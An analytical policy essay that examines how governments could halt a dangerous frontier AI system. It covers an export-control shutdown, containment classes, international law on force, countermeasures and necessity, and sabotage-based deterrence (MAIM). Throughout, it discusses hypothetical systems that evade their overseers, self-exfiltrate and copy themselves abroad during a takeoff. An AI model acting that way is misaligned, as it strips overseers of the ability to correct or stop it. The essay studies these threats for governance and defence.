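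American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The worldwide shutdown was thus a side effect. A company that could check its customers' nationality might have complied fully with the order and kept serving Americans. Such a partial shutdown would be useless against a model acting on its own, which could be just as dangerous whoever had started it.

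The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce cited its power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But people who use a hosted model receive only its answers, and Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access.

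Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. It finds this unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an expert can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the authority plausible, but the critics' reading fits Commerce's earlier advice better.

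These doubts did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied. A customer sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A developer that believed it was days from superintelligence might sue the same day, and a judge who doubted the government's authority could suspend the order.

Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing or agreed thresholds, and says outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. A company that suspects a grudge is more likely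 to resist, which causes delay in an emergency.

The Lieu–Moran bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a more suitable tool. CyberScoop reports that a federal cybersecurity agency could order developers to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Those means matter as much as the power to give orders, because a company can't carry out an order if its engineers have no way to do so. Meanwhile, the administration has relied on a "voluntary framework" for advanced models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to make it public, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge or rehearse.

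### What it would take to stop a system that resists

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they would disrupt. The June order was not even a full Class 0 measure.

| Class | What people would shut down or isolate | Nearest real timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model, or at most a single data centre | About a day, for OpenAI to stop its tests and trace the Hugging Face break-in |
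| 1 | Groups of data centres, cloud regions, networks and autonomous robots | No comparable AI incident |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | No comparable AI incident |

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers lost access, but Anthropic still had the weights, and the order did not stop its American staff from running them. In a takeoff, that internal use would be the main danger, because the system would be doing AI research for its developer. A full Class 0 halt would also have to stop the internal runs, cut the system off from networks, and disable any passwords it had obtained.

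A fast response would help most during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the brief period when a capable system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. Once the system has set up copies elsewhere, he expects the response to involve a great many data centres instead of one, because a system that has spread beyond one building has probably spread widely.

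A Class 1 shutdown works only if the system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can find and control, and the system might have moved onto consumer devices instead. Cutting power to a building could take minutes once everyone agreed on the building, but finding hundreds of copies could take far longer than the 28 hours of June. According to a RAND analysis that Gruetzemacher cites, completely shutting down the world's networks would be particularly difficult. He thinks a partial shutdown could still disrupt the system, but the system would probably keep spreading.

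Class 2 has the worst timing problem because leaders would turn to it last, when they had the least time, and would need the most evidence to use it. A widespread loss of power could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would require very high confidence and approval at the highest political level. He concedes that such confidence may be slow to arrive. He proposes preparing for a shutdown, for example by making food supplies and power systems more resilient. If leaders knew the harm would be manageable, they could order a shutdown sooner and on weaker evidence.

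### China's emergency system

The United States improvised with export law, whereas China already has a general emergency system that it could apply to AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and recovery. The system assigns responsibilities in advance, so in principle officials would not have to decide during a crisis which ministry was in charge.

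In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. However, they are not binding, and China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues consider preparation for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

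In early 2026, China's regulators moved swiftly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The restrictions applied to state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an official cybersecurity body warned that the agent could misunderstand its instructions and delete important data. But regulators could restrict only OpenClaw's users, because anyone with a copy of an open-source program can run it and no company could withdraw it. The American order worked quickly partly because every request to Fable 5 went through servers that its developer or a few cloud partners controlled.

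Chinese officials might be able to stop a hosted model even faster than American officials could, because a company in China would be less able to fight the order in court. No public case has tested this.

### Why bans on Grok stopped at the border

Governments that do not host a model have far less power over it. When Grok began producing sexualised images of real people in large numbers in December 2025, many governments responded within days. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that offers Grok. India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images.

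Grok's developer, xAI, then blocked such images in the countries where they were illegal, but users elsewhere could still make them. Indonesia could not compel anyone outside its borders to act.

Just Security attributes the failure to a lack of channels for rapid coordination, and argues that without them nobody could have stopped the images. The June order casts doubt on the second claim, because a single host government ended worldwide access to Fable 5 in about a day. The American responses to Grok that Just Security lists came from California's attorney general and some US senators, none of whom could have done the same. With better coordination, the other governments could have put more pressure on xAI and Washington, but one of the two would still have had to act.

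Just Security also proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that would exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. That would have been quick enough for Grok, but it could take up two-thirds of the window in the 72-hour example.

### Whether national power is enough

The June case supports an argument that international crisis mechanisms are unnecessary. The United States hosts most of the known advanced compute, and its government reached a leading developer within a day, without needing a vote or risking a veto. The argument would hold if a dangerous system were still inside one data centre and the host government recognised the danger.

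A halt in one country does not stop models developed elsewhere. The June order did not affect Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The administration's later framework also leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's advanced open models. Because anyone can download the weights of these models, even the Chinese government could not recall every copy.

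In a takeoff, a national halt delays the danger only until a foreign developer catches up. If the United States stopped all its developers while the nearest foreign company, three months behind, kept going, that company could reach the same dangerous point three months later. Those months would be valuable for defence, but American leaders might hesitate to give up their lead. An international arrangement could assure them that others would stop too, without requiring international approval for the first shutdown.

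Repeated unilateral halts may also make the next crisis harder to manage. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries which see Washington cut off access have a strong incentive to build their own advanced models. If they succeed, a complete halt will require more governments to act.

Once an AI system has copied itself abroad, its home government must persuade other governments to shut down the copies or consider acting on their territory without permission.

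## When a state may lawfully act against an AI threat abroad

A government has several legal ways to stop an AI system in another country, each with its own conditions. Those that permit armed force mostly require an attack that has begun or is about to begin, but containment works best before an attack is imminent.

### Force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. A state may still use force on another's territory if that state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence. The Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace before any attack, so its approval is the only undisputed basis for a preventive strike. But any permanent member can veto it, and even after North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, the Council took about three days to recommend military help.

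Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its actions to the Security Council immediately, but it does not have to wait for the Council to vote. Its response must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not work, and no greater than needed to end the attack.

In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The United States instead treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, as Roscini (2026) notes in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. If an AI system damaged a single foreign electricity substation, that might justify force in the American view but not in the Court's.

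### How close an attack must be

Anticipatory self-defence is force against an armed attack that has not yet happened but that the defending state says is imminent. Lawyers judge it by the classic test from the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into New York State and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

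Many states reject the use of force even against an imminent attack, because Article 51 of the UN Charter mentions only an attack that occurs. Roscini says the point remains debated. If the law does allow such force, he thinks the attack must be unavoidable and so near that the victim has no time for any other response. He finds no basis in the Charter or in state practice for using force against an attack that is merely possible.

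On a strict reading, a state might not gain the right to use force until after containment had failed. In the 307-day example, a system showed signs of evading its overseers on day 250 and copied itself abroad on day 262. If it were going to attack another country's power grid on day 290, that country could use force from perhaps day 289, almost four weeks after the system had spread.

Some lawyers would therefore judge the use of force by whether it is the victim's last chance to act, rather than by how soon the attack will come. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, defends this test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He would allow force if an adversary has committed itself to an attack and has the means to carry it out, and if the victim is about to lose its last opportunity for an effective defence.

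In *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, Daniel Bethlehem (2012), a former British government legal adviser, proposed a similar approach to attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. He would judge imminence by several factors together, including the probability of an attack, the likely damage, and whether the state could act later with less harm to bystanders.

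Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argues against the test in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts at most four states that have claimed the right to act under it: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly opposed widening Article 51. Customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, so four governments cannot change it over the movement's objections.

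Heller also thinks the test would be dangerous if states did adopt it. In 2022 Schmitt wrote that force was unlawful unless the adversary was already capable of attacking. In 2025, writing about Iran, he accepted that force could be lawful if the adversary was only likely to acquire that capability soon. Heller objects that "soon" could mean a week or a year, and that nobody has said how likely the acquisition must be. He expects states to make honest mistakes about each other's intentions and, even more often, to use the test as a pretext. He concedes that requiring an attack to be already in progress may be too strict given hypersonic weapons.

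Heller has the better argument about current law, and AI makes his worry about vagueness more serious. A hostile government using a loose enough test could cite Anthropic's November filing on its accelerating research as evidence that a dangerous capability was near.

The wider test would also be of limited help in a takeoff. On day 261 of the example, the victim would be about to lose its best chance of containment, but it would know only that a system was evading oversight. Evasion alone would not meet Schmitt's original version of the test, which requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur".

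### How states reacted to Osirak and the strikes on Iran

The nearest precedents for an attack on an AI laboratory are Israel's strikes on projects that it feared would produce a nuclear weapon. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 but imposed no sanctions.

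On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined later that month. Nobody claimed that Iran already had a nuclear weapon. In March the US director of national intelligence had said American agencies still judged that Iran was not building one. Washington and Tehran were due to hold another round of talks two days after the first strikes. But the International Atomic Energy Agency had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations and could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

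Schmitt concluded that lawyers could reasonably argue either way, though the strikes failed the traditional test of imminence. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports harsher judgements. A group of UN human rights experts called the attacks "a blatant act of aggression", and the International Commission of Jurists said Israel had violated Iran's sovereignty.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The leaders of Britain, France and Germany said their countries had not taken part, but they did not condemn the strikes, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Canada and Australia supported the American action. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* contrasts these mild reactions with a broad consensus among international lawyers that the operation was illegal.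 However, Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the strikes.

Washington's own defence relied heavily on past attacks. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, cited years of Iranian attacks on the United States, Israel and others, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Laws of war* (2026). A government that wanted to bomb a foreign AI laboratory would seldom have such a history to cite.

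The allies' reactions are weak evidence that the law has changed, because in the statements that Just Security quotes, no ally claimed a legal right to strike early. They are better evidence of the political consequences. If a powerful state attacked a foreign data centre, some of its allies would probably stay silent.

But an unlawful strike gives the victim a right to strike back. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's immediate response against Israeli and American military targets began as lawful self-defence. If the targeted data centre were in China or the United States, that right would belong to a nuclear-armed state.

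### Whether a runaway system can commit an armed attack

An AI system might black out a foreign city without any government intending it. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) interprets the Nicaragua judgment to mean that an operation's scale and effects determine whether it is an armed attack, regardless of intent. On that reading, an accidental blackout could count as an armed attack.

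Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a state breaks Article 2(4) if its AI system uses force by mistake. Most specialists think that a breach requires intention, usually an intention to use force against the state that was hit. Buchan disagrees, noting that when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called the bombing a violation of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". He also finds that none of the position papers states have published on cyber operations makes intention or negligence a requirement. He warns that if states could excuse themselves by pleading a malfunction, the ban would have a large gap in the situations where AI is most likely to go wrong.

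Buchan limits this liability to harm that the state caused. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and courts also exclude effects that are too remote. One test they use is whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the result. After the incidents of 2026, a government could hardly argue that an AI agent breaking into foreign computers was unforeseeable.

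His argument about Article 2(4) is persuasive, although China never named that article in its complaint. But it does not establish that the victim of an accident may respond with force. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed specifically at American vessels, which suggests that intention still matters in deciding what counts as an armed attack. The requirement that force be necessary may settle many cases anyway. Bombing a data centre is unnecessary if the host government is already working to stop the system and has a fair chance of succeeding.

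A state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, even when they exceed their orders, so it would be responsible for a military AI system that went out of control. It is generally not responsible for a private company's system unless it directed or controlled the operation. The most capable systems belong to companies, so in most loss-of-control cases the victim would have no state to treat as the attacker.

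The "unwilling or unable" doctrine is an attempt to solve this problem for terrorism. Its supporters say a victim state may use force against an armed group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there will not or cannot stop the group. The United States relied on the doctrine in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have questioned it, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it.

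A host state that has lost control of an AI system is plainly unable to stop it. But the "unwilling or unable" doctrine addresses only the objection that the host did not consent, and the victim state must still show that an armed attack is under way or imminent. The doctrine also assumes an armed group with members and aims, so governments would have to agree to treat software the same way, and they would be arguing about this during the emergency.

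### Acting without force

A state may take any unfriendly step that breaks no obligation. It could stop chip exports to the host state or block traffic from that state's networks at its own border. Such steps need no legal justification and can begin at once. They may slow the spread of an AI system, but they cannot switch off a copy abroad.

Consent makes otherwise unlawful help lawful, within whatever limits the host state sets. It must come from someone with authority to speak for the state, so a data-centre manager's permission is not enough for a foreign agency to access its computers. A government can give consent in one telephone call or in advance by treaty.

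If the host has broken an obligation, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the host comply. For example, it could hack into the host's data centre to disconnect a copy of the AI system. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state should normally demand compliance and give notice first, though it may skip the notice if the matter is urgent. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international experts on how the law applies to cyber operations, accepts countermeasures in cyberspace. A minority of the experts would have allowed them to involve some force short of an armed attack.

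The host state's most likely breach would be failing to stop a danger it knew about. The leading case is Corfu Channel. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The Tallinn Manual applies the same duty to computers on a state's territory.

This gives a warning sent over a crisis channel some legal importance. Once a host has been told where a dangerous copy is, it can no longer claim it did not know, so the sender should include enough detail for the host to find the copy. But a host that tries its best and fails has probably not broken the duty. The victim then has no breach to justify countermeasures, even though the danger is as great as before.

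*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* examines whether states could lawfully let autonomous systems carry out countermeasures and similar responses. Software can respond within seconds, but would have difficulty establishing in that time which state was responsible for the original operation or what its government knew.

Whether a remote shutdown counts as force depends on its effects. Buchan notes that a growing number of states would treat cyber operations that disable networks or delete data as force if the results are comparable to those of a conventional attack. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* predicts that the vast majority of cyber operations will fall below that level. Disconnecting one rented server surely would, but wiping the machines of a hospital's cloud provider might count as force. Buchan thinks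 that even soldiers who enter a country and harm nobody have not used force, though they have violated its sovereignty and perhaps threatened force. Other lawyers disagree.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation if it did so to escape a grave danger. It doesn't require an attack or any fault by the host state, so it may suit the case of a runaway AI system better than self-defence does. The Tallinn experts thought a state could rely on necessity in responding to a cyber operation even if nobody knew who was behind it.

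Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, sets the conditions. An AI emergency would meet some of them more easily than others.

1. **An essential interest must be at stake.** The survival of a population or its power supply would qualify.
2. **The danger must be grave and imminent.** The state needs good evidence, but the Commission accepted that some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the plea.
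3. **The act must be the only way to avert the danger.** If the host would agree to a shutdown, the plea fails, even if asking is slower or costs more.
4. **The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the host or of the international community.** Isolating one data centre would usually pass. Cutting off a country's electricity probably would not.
5. **The state must not have contributed substantially to the danger.** This could exclude the country where the system was built, if poor regulation there let it escape.

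The fifth condition is awkward because the developer's home country would know most about the system and might be best able to stop it. That country's safest course would be to seek the host's consent and give its technical evidence to other threatened states, which could invoke necessity themselves.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of these rules in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros system. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing threats to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the Court accepted that these were essential interests but rejected Hungary's plea. It found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

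However, the Court added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This would let a state act earlier than the *Caroline* test allows, but only with very strong proof. A government might satisfy a court with records of a system copying itself from one country to the next, but almost certainly not with a forecast that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Hungary's failure shows that the gravity of a harm does not make up for doubt about whether it will happen.

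Necessity probably does not excuse armed force. Under the Commission's articles, it cannot justify breaking a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not set it aside, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression as one. Some think minor uses of force fall outside that ban. The Tallinn experts could not agree whether necessity ever permits force.

In 1967, Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that had run aground off Cornwall, to burn off its oil. No government protested, and the International Law Commission later treated the bombing as an example of necessity. Supporters of a wider reading of necessity can point to this case, but the ship lay outside any state's territory and its crew had left, whereas a data centre in a foreign city would be on another state's territory, with people nearby.

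In Corfu Channel, a closer and cautionary precedent, Britain swept the mines from Albanian waters without permission three weeks after the explosions, partly to secure evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had wronged Britain first, but the only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration to that effect. A state that illegally shut down a dangerous AI system without casualties might expect a similar outcome, though it might also owe compensation for the damage, even if a court accepted its plea of necessity.

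### Three cases

The table shows which routes would be open in three invented cases. The first two involve a copy of a runaway system in a foreign data centre. The third involves a foreign laboratory that still controls its system.

| Route | Host agrees to help | Host denies the problem | Rival's project is dangerous but under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
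| Consent | Yes | No | No |
| Countermeasures without force | No, because the host has done nothing wrong | Yes, if the host knew and failed to act | Only if the rival has broken a duty |
| Necessity without force | No, because consent is available | Yes, with strong evidence | Very unlikely |
| Self-defence | Unnecessary | Only if an armed attack has begun or, on the wider views, is imminent | No |

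The host state's consent settles nearly all the legal questions except what that consent covers. Permission for foreign engineers to disconnect one machine does not allow them to search the rest of the network. Nor can the host consent on behalf of a neighbour whose services would fail because of the operation. If the search spreads, the engineers will need wider permission at short notice. A standard consent form that officials could complete and sign within an hour would take little work to prepare.

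If the host state denies the problem and the threatened state has a 72-hour window, the threatened state could send the host its evidence and allow 12 hours for a reply. If the host refused to investigate, the threatened state could disconnect the copy remotely as a countermeasure. If the host had investigated in good faith and found nothing, it might have broken no duty, and the threatened state would do better to plead necessity. In either case, the threatened state should choose a measure it can undo, because a state that takes countermeasures over a breach that never happened is itself acting unlawfully.

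Bombing the building would be much harder to justify. Even a government that accepts the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would need to show that an attack was under way or about to start, and that a remote shutdown would not work. Mistakes are also harder to excuse once people have died. When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter, several governments seemed to accept that an honest and reasonable mistake might be lawful. Iran replied that gross negligence made the shootdown unlawful anyway. A state that bombed the building after ignoring the host's offer to share records would look negligent.

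The law is least favourable to intervention against **a rival's project that is still under control**, which is the case closest to Osirak. The rival has attacked nobody, and building a powerful AI system does not show that it has decided to attack. Intervention would therefore fail even Schmitt's test, which he used in 2022 to reject Russia's claim that it had invaded Ukraine in self-defence. It would also fail the requirement of necessity while the danger remains uncertain and the two governments can still talk.

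Cyber sabotage that fell short of force would not breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but it could still violate the rival state's sovereignty or the ban on intervening in its affairs. Governments might threaten it anyway as a deterrent.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law, partly through the right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe. If courts agreed, a government that let a reckless project continue would be in breach before any harm occurred, and other states might be able to take countermeasures. No court has ruled on the argument, and the accused government would say that its regulation was adequate.

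A treaty would make the law clearer. The draft by Scher and colleagues states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against a superintelligence project, given the scale and speed of the threat. Countries that signed it would have little ground to complain if others enforced it against them within its terms. But the treaty could not remove the rights of a country that refused to sign, and a government determined to build superintelligence would be the most likely to refuse.

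## Whether the threat of sabotage can replace a fast decision

Every mechanism described so far starts with a warning that something has already gone wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to prevent the emergency. Governments would hold back from racing to superintelligence because they expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If it worked, nobody would have to make a decision within 72 hours, because no government would start the project that forced it.

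### The argument for MAIM

The threat escalates in steps. A state would start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and then bomb its data centres. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Bombing a project that its developer still controls would almost certainly be illegal, but MAIM depends on what frightened governments would do regardless of the law.

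The reasoning has four premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. If it lost control, it would endanger them all anyway.
2. Rivals would therefore risk a conflict to stop such a project.
3. They could find the project and cripple it, because it would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
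4. The government behind the project would foresee this and prefer to slow down.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no government would make an all-out bid for superintelligence. They think a standoff based on the threat of sabotage is the default, and that governments should make it more stable by discussing what would provoke sabotage, keeping data centres away from cities and accepting inspections. They say they do not advocate attacks.

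In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in a similar chain, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance on China then delaying American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance on the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

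### Whether a rival could see the project in time

A state that threatens sabotage has to decide what would trigger it. Hendrycks's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger comes as late as possible, and that a recursion might finish before a foreign government had identified it and responded. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is plenty of time to disrupt it.

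The 307-day example shows when that reply works. AI does all the research from the start, so the project crosses the line on the first day. A rival that took 90 days to detect this and be sure of it would still have 217 days to act. But if a sudden discovery delivered the first four doublings at once, the takeoff would last 77 days and end before the rival was sure. If the first doubling took 10 days rather than 90, the takeoff would last 34 days. MAIM therefore has a reasonable chance of working in a takeoff of many months, but very little in one of a few weeks. Delaney points out that it doesn't suit a very slow takeoff either, since the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

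Foreign governments may also be watching the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1 model, which the Chinese company had trained with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. American analysts might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

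Both mistakes are more dangerous when governments know that a takeoff could be fast. A government that waits for better evidence might lose everything, so it has a reason to strike early. Its rival knows this and has a reason to strike earlier still. In 2025, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a warning Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence unstable with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show that explicit threats of sabotage would make the race safer.

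### Agreeing on the line, and believing the threat

Recursive self-improvement by AI may have no clear starting point. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks, to 46%, between March and October 2026. If the figure reached 80% the following spring, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the agents were still ordinary research assistants or already part of a bid for dominance. MIRI uses the term "salami slicing" for a state advancing this way, in steps too small to justify an attack.

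Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can still work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, use the same American policy as evidence against MAIM, since China would risk a nuclear response by launching a cyberattack on American data centres. If the vague American threat is as effective as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

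The proposal's other answer is that a state can communicate by escalating gradually. Starting with small acts of sabotage shows its rival what it won't tolerate and gives the rival a chance to back down before anyone fires a missile. This is one of the proposal's best features, but it takes time. If a government allowed three weeks at each of four steps to see whether its rival would respond, the whole process would take 84 days. In a 77-day takeoff, the government would have to skip steps, and an attack that began with missiles would look much more like the start of a war.

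### How much time sabotage would buy

An attack on a training run may destroy little more than the work done since the developer last saved a copy. MIRI also doubts that attacks on hardware would reach enough of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. Those exercises were few, and their rules reflect what their designers expected, so they are weak evidence at best.

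In the simple model of a takeoff, research speed is proportional to the number of chips. If saboteurs destroy a fraction *f* of the chips and nobody replaces them, the time remaining changes from *T* to

*T* / (1 − *f*)

With 30 days left, destroying 11% of the chips would add less than four days, and destroying half would add 30. To gain the six months in Delaney's definition, the attackers would have to destroy about 86%. Mazarr doubts that either country could do this without nuclear weapons, because it would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland. Delaney notes that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years, but China would then be using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed country.

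Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the industry is currently very exposed. Data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, and most laboratories have lax security. They add that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A blockade would matter before a takeoff but would have almost no effect on chips already running. Military attacks on data centres are no longer hypothetical, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States. However, neither host country had nuclear weapons, and damaging a few sites is much easier than disabling most of a superpower's compute.

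### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses that logic in a formula. Let *V* be the value of winning, π the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage to the attacker if it fails, and *I* the upfront cost. A first strike is worthwhile only if

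*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, in arbitrary units. If a strike has a 90% chance of disarming the enemy, it is justified when victory is worth more than about 122. If the enemy hides enough missiles to cut that chance to 10%, victory must be worth more than 9,100. Each side can then safely wait, because the other has little reason to attack. The paper argues that a race to superintelligence lacks this protection, because the winner would face no retaliation and a rival that waited might be dominated, or ruined along with everyone else if the winner lost control of its system.

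MAIM is meant to make up for this by making a bid for superintelligence likely to fail. The same formula applies if π is the chance that the project survives sabotage. Suppose that chance is also 10%. Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a victim of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would have given up by halting voluntarily. *D* is therefore small. If it is 10, the bid is worthwhile whenever the prize is worth more than 190, or 19 times the upfront cost. A government that expected to gain permanent security, or feared that its rival would, could easily value the prize at more than that.

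Threatening a wider war would raise *D*, and MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need such a threat. But MAIM would then no longer be a limited plan to disable computers. The attacker would also have to convince its rival that it was willing to fight a nuclear power over something that might not be an emergency.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say critics take the analogy too literally. They see MAIM as a form of pre-emption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it needs to last only until the two sides can verify each other's restraint. Iran is a discouraging example, because five months after they made the comparison, the United States and Israel attacked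 it for the second time in nine months, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What happens once control is lost

Deterrence works by changing what a government expects to gain from a decision. If an AI system is already acting against its developer's wishes, the developer's government may want to stop it as much as any rival does, in which case threatening that government achieves nothing. The system might take account of the threat, but a likely result is that it would copy itself elsewhere sooner, before anyone bombed the data centre.

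A rival could still use its sabotage tools to help contain the system, but it would need to learn of the problem quickly. In the 307-day example, the system spread abroad 12 days after the first signs of evasion. If the rival's intelligence agencies were 90 days behind, they would learn of those signs a month after the takeoff had ended.

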